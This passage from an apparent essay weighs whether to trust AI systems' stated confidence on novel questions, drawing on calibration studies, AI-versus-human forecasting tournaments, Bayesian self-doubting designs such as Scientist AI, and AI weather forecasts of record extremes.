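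The GSM8K row is the most relevant to the argument for deference, because those problems were new to both versions. Learning from four kinds of question instead of one improved discrimination on a fifth, as we would expect if broader training helps with new kinds of question. Calibration on GSM8K improved too, but the errors went from mostly underconfident to overconfident, so a user could not have known in advance whether to adjust the model's confidence up or down.

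These models are now old, and newer methods carry calibration further. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to state their confidence twice, once before reasoning about a problem and once after answering it. During training, they compared the first figure with the share of right answers over several attempts at the same problem, and the second with whether that particular answer was right. All of the training problems were mathematical. The researchers then tested the models on GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that these models mostly get wrong). These are the results for the larger of two models, using its confidence after answering:

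| Test | Accuracy after training | Calibration error before training | Calibration error after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82% | 0.137 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 58% | 0.248 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 57% | 0.298 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.887 | 0.399 |

On science questions, the model ended up almost as well calibrated as on the mathematics it had trained on, a striking result, although GPQA supplied only 198 questions. On SimpleQA, the error more than halved but stayed very large. The model got only 5% of those answers right, so nearly all of the error must be overconfidence, which puts its average confidence at about 45%. Calibration therefore carried over well to subjects where the model was right more than half the time, but poorly to the one where it was nearly always wrong. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that stated confidence will warn users away from questions beyond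 the model's ability.

Both of these methods need right answers to learn from. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) calibrate confidence without them. They ask a model each question twice and record only whether the two answers match. They then pool many questions with similar confidence scores and replace each score with the share of questions in its pool whose two answers matched. A developer could do this in a new field before anyone knew the right answers.

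The method works to the extent that a model's agreement with itself follows its accuracy. Let $Z$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if not, let $S$ be the chance that a second attempt gives the same answer, and let $C$ be the confidence that the method reports. Then

$$|E[Z \mid C] - C| \;\le\; |E[S \mid C] - C| + |E[Z - S \mid C]|$$

The left side is the gap between accuracy and confidence. The first term on the right is the gap between agreement and confidence, which the method provably shrinks as it processes more questions from the same population. The last term is the gap between accuracy and agreement, which unlabelled data cannot reduce. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, agreement is perfect and the method will report high confidence.

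Zollo and colleagues also tested the method on languages and datasets other than those they had fitted it to, where their mathematical guarantee no longer holds. The calibration error averaged 0.110, compared with 0.175 for the models' own token probabilities. When they fitted the method to one set of factual questions and tested it on another, the error fell from 0.290 to 0.157, but with mathematics problems it fell only from 0.101 to 0.095. A simpler version that only rescaled the token probabilities raised the mathematics error to 0.140.

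In all three studies, the test questions were new to the confidence training, but the models' original training had covered science and trivia, and people already knew the answers. The results are good evidence that a model's confidence can stay reliable on a new kind of question about familiar material. They are much weaker evidence about questions that nobody can answer yet.

### Forecasts of events that had not happened

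Forecasting tournaments come closer to novel situations, because nobody knows the outcomes in advance. They also test confidence directly, because each forecast is a probability. Someone who accepts a system's forecast of a 70% chance is also accepting how confident the system is.

The best-known comparison of AI and human forecasters is *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a continuously updated benchmark. The research organization Epoch AI notes that models cannot have learned the outcomes in training. Half of the questions, called dataset questions, are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The rest, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The AI forecasters are compared with a group of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting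 tournaments.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system came from Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about novel, one-off events. The gap had closed quickly. An earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, had put the best model's Brier score at 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081, and had projected parity for late 2026.

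"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data did not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it. The human data are also limited. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the public data, counts 39 superforecasters who forecast once, in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. AI systems had answered as many as 3,076 market questions, none of them among those 57, so the ranking depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

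Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, although research shows that teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the criticism is fair. *Not So Fast* also disputes how novel the market questions are. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

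A more serious problem for deference in novel cases is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question, from ten days before their forecasts were due. Dominus compared runs of the benchmark's own baseline models with and without that price. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. The superforecasters, who also had the price, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

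The baseline models did hardly better than chance on market questions when they weren't given the market price. They also had no access to news, so their scores understate what a complete forecasting system can do without a price. But the best scores still come from systems that could start from a human crowd's estimate. A new kind of event may have no market, and a record of improving on market prices is weaker evidence about forecasts made without them.

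The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions over the same period, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In a tournament on events resolving between January and May 2026, both teams answered the same 99 questions, on subjects from elections to pandemics. The bot team's average score against the professionals was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal performance, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put the professionals' lead in the following season at 0.26 points per question, far too small to distinguish from zero.

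An AI system also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to humans and bots, on 5 September 2026. The Hindustan Times reported that other AI systems finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the development of data centres, and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been on a particular ship. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he concluded in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that they were now close.

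The cup is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. It covers only four months, its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and many of them barely take part. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, found that only 54 of the 1,130 entrants in the spring 2026 cup forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. The summer cup's scoring gave the most points to whoever was closest to the truth for longest, which probably favours a bot that can update every forecast whenever the news changes.

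A good tournament score also doesn't guarantee good calibration. The same review reports that a standard correction to the bots' probabilities, fitted to forecasts from the first half of 2025, improved their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. If the bots had been well calibrated, the correction would have barely improved the score. The tournaments therefore support the claim that the best AI systems forecast about as well as very good humans over a few months, but not that every probability they state is reliable.

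### The human alternative

Superforecasters set a high standard, because most human judgment is much worse. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The average expert did roughly as well as someone who gives every possible outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends will continue. Events the experts considered impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they considered certain did not happen. Specialists were hardly better in their own fields than well-informed outsiders.

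Tetlock's experts answered the kind of question people ask experts, often with no close precedent, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. An expert who sounds fluent and confident can mislead people, just as a chatbot can. Critics of deferring to AI who would rely on an expert's intuition instead therefore have to explain why that intuition deserves more trust.

Some people predict new events much better than this. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that would not 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. So the claim that there is no better adviser is false for anyone who can consult a good team of superforecasters on a question where the AI has no comparable record.

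Few people can consult superforecasters, whose forecasts can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. One AI company offers a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars. For most users, the realistic alternative to AI is their own opinion or a colleague's. AI systems passed that standard while superforecasters were still ahead of them. In an update from that period, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median forecast from members of the public had fallen in a year from second place on its leaderboard to twenty-second.

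### What it takes to defer to an expert

Philosophers have studied when one person should adopt another's probabilities. Gaifman (1988), in *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities*, gave a definition that later work builds on. Suppose $P$ is your own probability and $\pi$ is that of a possible expert. You treat $\pi$ as an expert about an event $A$ if, for every value $x$,

$$P(A \mid \pi(A) = x) = x$$

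Deferring to an expert means that if all you learned was that the expert gives rain a 70% chance, you would give it 70% too. This is the same equation as calibration, except that it concerns your expectations about the expert rather than the expert's past results. A track record matters because it is one of the best reasons to have such expectations.

The definition leads to trouble when it covers all of an expert's opinions and the expert is *modest*, which means unsure whether its own probabilities are the right ones. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, show that standard principles of this type become inconsistent when applied to modest experts. That would rule out most advisers worth having. They propose a weaker condition. For any quantity $X$ and any threshold $t$,

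$$E_P\big[X \mid E_\pi[X] \ge t\big] \ge t$$

Here $E$ is an expected value. If you learn that the expert expects a project to earn at least $1 million, you should expect that too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when you would rather base any decision on the expert's opinions than on your own. It also holds exactly when you always expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours.

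This supports deference because the expert doesn't have to be perfect or certain. You only have to expect it to be more accurate than you are. But the condition covers *every* decision, and few AI systems would meet it for a new kind of question. For example, a system fails if it states 90% confidence and you expect it to be right a third of the time. If $X$ is 1 when its answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the system's expected value for $X$ is at least 0.9, while yours is 0.33. You can still have good reason to rely on such a system for some decisions.

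### Right a third of the time, at 90% confidence

On the novel questions in the invented record of 1,000 answers, the system stated 90% confidence every time and was right 33% of the time. Suppose a person answering the same questions alone is right 25% of the time.

If the person has to answer every question and has no other information, adopting the system's answers gains eight right answers per hundred. The system's confidence doesn't affect this. But a person who also believes the 90% will make bad decisions about what to do with the answers. Suppose that acting on a right answer earns one unit, acting on a wrong one loses one unit, and doing nothing earns nothing:

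| Choice | Expected result per question |
|---|---|
| Act on the system's answer | 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.34 |
| Act on one's own answer | 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Act on the system's answer, as it looks to someone who believes the 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 = +0.80 |

Acting on the system's answer is better than acting on one's own, but doing nothing is better than either. Someone who believes the stated confidence would act every time and lose about a third of a unit per question. At 33% accuracy, acting is worthwhile only if the gain from a right answer is at least about twice the loss from a wrong one. At 90%, it would be worthwhile even if the gain were only a ninth of the loss. The false confidence therefore leads people to act when they shouldn't whenever the ratio of gain to loss is between one ninth and two, which probably includes many real decisions. If a right answer earned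 three units, acting on the system's answer would be the best choice, with an expected gain of 0.32 units, while acting on one's own answer would only break even.

Checking whether a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy takes far less evidence than checking whether it is more accurate than a person. On four independent novel questions, a system that is 90% accurate would get two or more wrong only about 5% of the time, while one that is 33% accurate would do so about 89% of the time. But to show that 33% accuracy is better than 25%, by the same statistical standard as in the previous section, the person and the system would both have to answer about 400 questions. A new field rarely has that many scored questions. The evidence that the system is the better adviser therefore has to come mostly from its record in other fields, and the case for deference depends on how well that record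 predicts its accuracy in the new one.

This matters less than it may seem, because a person who must give some answer needs only a reasonable estimate of which answer is more likely to be right, not proof at the 5% level. If the two advisers are nearly equally reliable, choosing the worse one makes little difference to the chance of being right.

Deference also doesn't have to cover every question. The person's 25% is an average, and some of her right answers may rest on information the system lacks, such as a conversation with someone involved. If she could recognize every question she gets right, and the system were still right on 33% of the rest, she could keep those answers and adopt the system's for the other questions. She would then be right about half the time, better than either alone. Nobody recognizes their own right answers that reliably, but even a partial ability to do so would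 be a reason not to adopt all of the system's answers.

### Do tournaments choose the easy questions?

Tournament organizers need questions that resolve soon and have clear answers, so their questions are not a random sample of what people want to know. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted in April 2026 that only a fraction of that benchmark's questions had resolved, and most of those were dataset questions and questions with the shortest time horizons. Someone deciding whether to build a power station or how to regulate a new technology needs forecasts many years ahead, about outcomes that may be hard to define. Critics of deference would say the tournament record has too few questions of this kind.

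This is a sound objection to believing the system's confidence, since good calibration over four months does not guarantee good calibration over ten years. It is a weaker objection to preferring the system's answer over a human's, because superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions that resolved soon and clearly.

The comparison depends on whether AI systems lose more accuracy than people do on harder questions. Suppose a system is right on 60% of short-range questions and a person on 55%. If both lose 20 points on long-range questions, the system still leads by 5. If the system loses 30 points and the person 15, the person leads by 10. So a small lead in tournaments can easily reverse on questions the tournaments leave out, though a large lead is less likely to.

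The limited evidence on this gives some support to the critics. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 essay, accepts that AI systems equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and says the main thing left to measure is how much worse they do on other kinds. One kind is the conditional question, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chances of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts consulted for the essay thought AI systems were probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but wouldn't guess whether the systems were better or worse than the average smart person.

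Long-range forecasts are even less settled. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this rigorously. That is a reason for people who can consult top forecasters to ask them about conditional or long-range questions and treat the AI forecast as a second opinion. People who can't are left with their own judgment and the AI system's, and neither has a measured record on such questions. For them, the tournament results are only a slight reason to prefer the system's answer, and no reason to believe its stated confidence.

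## The case for systems built to doubt themselves outside their data

The critics and the defenders of deference both ask whether past results justify believing a system's confidence. A third group of researchers wants to change how the system arrives at that confidence. They argue that if confidence fell automatically whenever the data couldn't settle a question, people could believe high confidence even in a field where nobody had scored any of the system's answers. Such systems are usually Bayesian. They keep every hypothesis that fits the data and become less confident when those hypotheses disagree.

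### How disagreement lowers confidence

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a set of hypotheses and give each a *prior* probability, its weight before any data arrive.
2. After each observation, multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. The results are the *posterior* probabilities.
3. For a new question, take each hypothesis's prediction and average them, using the posterior probabilities as weights.
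4. If the predictions differ too much, withhold the answer or ask for help.

In symbols, with $D$ for the data, $h$ for a hypothesis and $y$ for a possible answer to question $x$,

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_h P(h \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, h), \qquad P(h \mid D) \propto P(h)\,P(D \mid h)$$

Suppose engineers have tested a type of steel cable many times with loads of up to 10 tonnes, and it has nearly always held. A system considers two hypotheses. On the strong-cable hypothesis, the cable holds 99% of the time at any load up to 20 tonnes. On the weak-cable hypothesis, it holds 99% of the time up to 12 tonnes, but only 5% of the time above that. The system started with weights of 70% on the first and 30% on the second. The tests haven't changed those weights, because every result was equally likely under both hypotheses.

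For a load of 8 tonnes, both hypotheses give the cable a 99% chance of holding, so the system is 99% confident. For 15 tonnes, its confidence is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 71%. Confidence drops by 28 points even though nobody has tested a load above 10 tonnes. If someone then tests 15 tonnes and the cable holds, the weight of the weak-cable hypothesis falls from 30% to 2%, and confidence at that load rises to 97%.

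The drop in confidence came entirely from the prior. If the system had started with a weight of only 0.1% on the weak-cable hypothesis, its confidence at 15 tonnes would have been 98.9%, and no number of tests below 10 tonnes would have changed that. The system needs a sensible prior rather than a track record at high loads, and the existing data can't show whether its prior is sensible.

A worse problem arises when every hypothesis is wrong in the same way. Suppose all the tests took place in warm weather, and this steel becomes brittle below freezing, so that a cable carrying 8 tonnes holds only 20% of the time. Neither hypothesis includes temperature, so on a freezing day both still predict a 99% chance that the cable will hold, and the system reports 99% confidence. The calculation shows no sign of a problem because the hypotheses agree, and more tests in warm weather wouldn't reveal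 one, however many were run.

### Learners that answer "I don't know"

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) studied a strict version of this idea. A learning algorithm receives questions one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. It must either answer accurately or return "I don't know". When it returns "I don't know", it receives the right answer, sometimes with noise. One inaccurate answer fails the whole run. The probability of failure must stay below a chosen level, and the number of "I don't know" responses below a fixed limit.

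If there is no noise and the number of hypotheses is finite, a simple algorithm can detect when its data don't settle the answer. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far and makes a prediction only when all of them agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know." Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with $|H|$ hypotheses the algorithm outputs it at most $|H| - 1$ times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the algorithm outputs "I don't know" at most 89 times before it can predict fights perfectly. An algorithm that memorized the result for each group of customers might do so 1,024 times.

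Such a learner can also answer some questions unlike any it has seen. Suppose the cost of using a road depends on three features, each of which adds a fixed but unknown amount. A road with all three features costs 3, and a road with only the first costs 1. A road with the second and third features must then cost 2, so the learner can answer even though it has never seen one. A road with only the third feature is also new, but the remaining hypotheses disagree about its cost, so the learner returns "I don't know".

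The learner's accuracy is guaranteed only if the truth is among its hypotheses. In another of their examples, the hypotheses are straight lines and V-shaped curves, which give the distance from an unknown point. An input of 2 gives 2 and an input of 8 gives 4, which leaves one line and one V. For an input of 1, the V predicts 3 and the line predicts 5/3, so the learner outputs "I don't know", receives the correct answer, 3, and discards the line. From then on it answers every question. If the true curve were a V that levels off at a height of 10, the learner would still answer 96 for an input of 100, when the correct answer is 10. The limit on "I don't know" responses applies even when the truth is missing from the hypotheses, so the learner must eventually stop giving them, whether or not it has found the truth.

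Caution can also require far more help. Suppose a rule gives "yes" only when certain conditions, out of 40 possible ones, are all met. A learner that is allowed to guess can find the rule with at most 41 mistakes, but one that is never allowed to be wrong may need on the order of a million requests for help. Noise increases the amount of data needed. The method that Li and colleagues describe needs 738 tosses to learn a biased coin's chance of heads to within 5 percentage points with 95% reliability.

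### Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

Averaging may be too optimistic when a single failure would be a disaster. At 15 tonnes the average probability that the cable breaks is 29%, but it is 95% if the weak-cable hypothesis is true. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case among its plausible models of the world. It takes its most probable models until they cover more than a fixed share $\beta$ of the posterior, then chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. It lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the next action when the mentor seems likely to do much better or when every plan might earn no reward.

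They prove that in the long run this agent does at least as well as its mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true model. The proof uses a second model that matches the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and $c_E$ is the prior probability of this second model divided by that of the true one. No data from before $E$ can separate the two models, just as no test below 10 tonnes could separate the two cable hypotheses. If $\beta$ is high enough, the second model stays in the set the agent considers, and the agent avoids $E$ or leaves the decision to the mentor.

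A strength of the result is that nobody has to define which events are bad. But the theorem covers unprecedented events whether they are beneficial or disastrous, and the required pessimism can be extreme. If the true model has a prior of 1% and $c_E$ is 0.1, a 95% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 99.995%. The results also assume that the true world and the mentor's behaviour are both among the models considered. In general, no computer could carry out the agent's calculations in a reasonable time.

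Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar reasoning to a filter that blocks another system's dangerous actions. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the highest estimate of harm on the committee can't be lower than the correct one. Since some theories are far more plausible than others, the filter ignores the least plausible. It keeps each theory whose posterior probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory $\tau^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

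$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*, D) \;\le\; \max_{\tau\ \text{kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D)$$

for every action $x$ at every point in time, even if the data change over time. For the cable at 15 tonnes, this bound is 95%. On the freezing day it is 1%, although the true risk is 80%, because the worst case among hypotheses that ignore temperature also ignores temperature.

Bengio and colleagues tested the filter in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which too large a reward set off an explosion that ended the game. With $\alpha$ near zero, the filter rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near one, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the filter did about as well as one that averaged over the posterior. The problem was small, with 1,024 hypotheses, and the true hypothesis was always one of them.

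### What exists of Scientist AI

The most ambitious plan for such a system is Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. LawZero launched with $30 million and over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. It planned to demonstrate the method first, then ask donors, governments or AI companies for the resources to train a system as large as the leading models.

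*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. The developers would first rewrite the training data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X". The system would learn from the fact that someone made the claim, and estimate the probability that X itself is true. Training would push these estimates towards the Bayesian posterior, and would never reward the system for the effects of its answers on the world. The system could answer directly or average over several possible explanations, and a separate layer could withhold an answer.

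*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a summary of a talk by Bengio, claims that we can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence. The 2026 paper claims less. It calls a prediction "honest" if it approximates the posterior and ignores the answer's consequences. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior can be wrong if the hypotheses are wrong, the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. They argue that with enough computation, the system will almost never be confident when the exact posterior isn't. This doesn't help on the freezing day, when the exact posterior is itself 99% confident.

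Most of what LawZero had published about Scientist AI by late 2026 was theory. Its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), presents a mathematical framework, and the paper lists requirements for rewriting the training data but gives no finished algorithm. There seem to be no published measurements of a trained Scientist AI, so nobody yet knows whether its confidence would drop where it should.

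Other researchers have tested whether existing models have one of the properties it would need. A Bayesian system's direct answer to a question must match what its answers to the parts of the question imply:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) checked this for seven current models by asking for each probability in a separate conversation. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two sides differed by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when he reworded the questions. In every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, so a developer could use them as a warning sign without knowing the right answers. But answers that passed the check were still off by the equivalent of 5 to 10 points on average, for probabilities near 50%. Part of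 that error came from questions that used words such as "usually" instead of numbers.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first. When they reasoned first, they calculated nearly exact posteriors over ten pieces of evidence. Calculating updates therefore seems to be becoming less of an obstacle. But both studies used problems for which the researchers could calculate the right probability, so they don't show what happens when the right hypothesis is missing.

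### Is the truth among the hypotheses?

Every guarantee in this section holds only if the true hypothesis has some prior probability. That is a reasonable assumption for a coin or a bar fight, but nobody can list every way a new virus might spread, so the true one may be left out.

Cohen and Hutter point out that it is harmless to assume the set of models contains the truth if the set includes every model a computer could in principle run. But the weights have to add up to 1, so in a set that large the true model may start with a tiny weight. If it takes 100 bits to write down, a common type of prior gives it a weight of about $2^{-100}$. For a 95% guarantee, the harm filter would then have to keep models with a relative weight as low as $4 \times 10^{-32}$. Some of those would probably predict disaster from almost any action, so the filter would block nearly everything.

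Data help by eliminating theories that fit badly. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start, which could greatly raise the true model's weight. But theories that match the true model on all past data and differ only on the new case keep their weight relative to it, and those are the theories that matter for a novel question. The system's designer has to choose between a small set of hypotheses, which risks confident error, and a very large one, which risks constant doubt.

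A theory close to the truth is good enough only if it is also approximately right about the new case. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that when the set of theories doesn't contain the truth, the posterior can still settle on the theories closest to it. But "closest" here means best at predicting the kind of data already seen. Both cable hypotheses predict that data very well, yet both are 79 points too confident on the freezing day. Relying on the closest theory therefore requires the same assumption about resemblance that critics of deference question.

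A designer could also add a catch-all hypothesis that something else is going on. Suppose it starts with a weight of 5% and assigns a 50% chance to every outcome. After ten cables hold, its weight is below 0.01%, because the other hypotheses predicted those results much better. To keep its weight, the catch-all must match the others' predictions on familiar cases and be less certain only on new ones, so somebody has to specify beforehand what counts as new.

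Supporters of the Bayesian approach can reasonably reply that the designer doesn't need to know that cold makes steel brittle. If the engineers recorded the temperature of each test, the system can include the hypothesis that cables behave differently below the lowest temperature tested. This works for any variable the engineers recorded, but not for those they didn't. And with thousands of variables, nearly every new case will be outside the old range in some respect.

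Nobody can calculate an exact posterior over all the large neural networks that would fit the data, so developers often use an ensemble instead and treat disagreement among its members as a sign of uncertainty. The members usually learn from the same data, and if those data contain no cold days, no member has learned about cold days. Language models from different companies also learn from much of the same public text.

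Some simple algebra shows how misleading their agreement can be. Suppose that each of $M$ members has an error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two members have a correlation of $\rho$. Then

$$\text{squared error of the average} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right), \qquad \text{variance among members} = \sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

where both are expected values. With ten members and a correlation of 0.9, the first is $0.91\sigma^2$ and the second only $0.10\sigma^2$, so the typical error is about three times as large as the disagreement suggests. Adding members barely helps, because the shared part of the error remains.

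Researchers have to measure how much current models' errors overlap. In the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles held up best on distorted photographs, so disagreement among their members carried some information. Potash found that the persistent inconsistencies of different language models differed in direction, which suggests that comparing models could expose some errors. But DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3, which come from different developers, made the same kind of mistake on a problem about batteries. Both reported how often batteries charged in a certain way had kept their capacity, without accounting for the production line, which had affected both the charging and the result.

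### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether calibration extends beyond a system's training data. Critics of deference see no good reason to expect this, while defenders expect it when a new question combines familiar parts. Supporters of self-doubting systems think it depends on how the system forms its confidence. Researchers can test all three views by withholding the most extreme or most recent cases during training and scoring the system on them afterwards. These tests cover only the kinds of novelty the researchers thought to withhold.

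The self-doubting approach also depends on recognising novelty in advance. A system that reliably flagged unfamiliar questions would answer much of the critics' argument, since people could believe its confidence on the rest. Partial recognition is much less useful. The model Finlay and colleagues trained became less confident on the factual questions it nearly always got wrong, but remained far too confident. Defenders of deference can tolerate such failures more easily if the person who would otherwise decide is no better at noticing that a case is new.

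Whether withholding a doubtful answer helps depends on what the person would do without the AI. It helps someone who can safely do nothing, but not someone who has to answer anyway and would be right even less often than the system. The same applies to an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, because the mentor may never have seen anything like them either.

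## Forecasts of weather beyond the historical record

Weather is the best field for measuring how machine-learned forecasts perform on unprecedented events. Forecasting centres issue global predictions every day, the outcomes are known within about two weeks, and thousands of places set new records for heat, cold or wind every year. Researchers can also compare AI forecasts with those of a strong physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). That model solves equations of atmospheric motion, and the same equations apply when the temperature passes an old record. AI weather models, which are a different kind of system from chatbots, learn from a few decades of past weather. They now match or beat the physics-based model on many standard tests, but those tests cover mostly ordinary days.

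Researchers can test how a model handles weather more extreme than any it has seen by withholding extreme cases from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* They trained several versions of a model called FourCastNet, some of them without the strongest tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5). The version trained without strong cyclones from any region could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. It forecast global weather about as well as the others, so its overall accuracy did not reveal this failure.

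In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of real record-breaking weather. They found the most extreme heat, cold and wind at each place between 1979 and 2017, then compared how well three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) and HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, predicted later weather that broke those records. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and the underestimates were larger when records were broken by wider margins. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI weather models have a structural difficulty with extrapolation. In a press release from KIT (2026), the German university where some of the team work, co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

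The three AI models were *deterministic*, meaning they give a single value for each place and time and no probabilities. Physics World reported that the team was starting to test probabilistic models as well. Two other groups published such tests in October 2026, and both argued that much of the apparent failure came from how the forecasts were scored.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose a town's record high is 40°C and a forecaster knows everything anyone could know three days ahead. Of 100 days with the same outlook, 60 will reach 37°C, 32 will reach 39°C, 6 will reach 41°C and 2 will reach 43°C. The average is 38°C. Developers usually train deterministic AI models to minimize squared error. The average minimizes expected squared error, so an ideal model of this type would predict 38°C on all 100 days.

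Over the 100 days, this forecast is neither too high nor too low. But the 8 days that broke the record averaged 41.5°C, so on those days it looks 3.5 degrees too low, and on the 2 hottest days it looks 5 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin even though no better single-value forecast exists. Now compare it with an alarmist who predicts 41.5°C every time:

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all 100 days | Mean squared error, the 8 record days | False alarms |
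|---|---|---|---|
| 38°C every day | 1.96 | 13.00 | 0 |
| 41.5°C every day | 14.21 | 0.75 | 92 |

Scoring forecasts only on days with record weather strongly favors an alarmist forecaster. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*, because a forecaster who expects to be judged only on extremes does best by always predicting them.

The general argument, which Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) set out in *Beyond the record*, is short. Let $\mu$ be the ideal average forecast, $Z$ the outcome and $u$ a threshold that the outcome sometimes exceeds. Then

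$$E[\mu - Z \mid Z > u] = \mu - E[Z \mid Z > u] < 0$$

The average $\mu$ includes the milder outcomes that the selection excludes, so it is lower than the average of the outcomes that remain. Raising $u$ excludes more of the milder outcomes, so the gap between the two averages widens or stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues would therefore have seen some underprediction, growing with the margin, even from a perfect model of this type. The pattern is weak evidence that the AI models can't extrapolate, though it doesn't show that they can, because a model that predicted the average perfectly and a model that failed to extrapolate would both produce it. HRES has an advantage in such a test because it is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, not an average, and single simulations sometimes overshoot.

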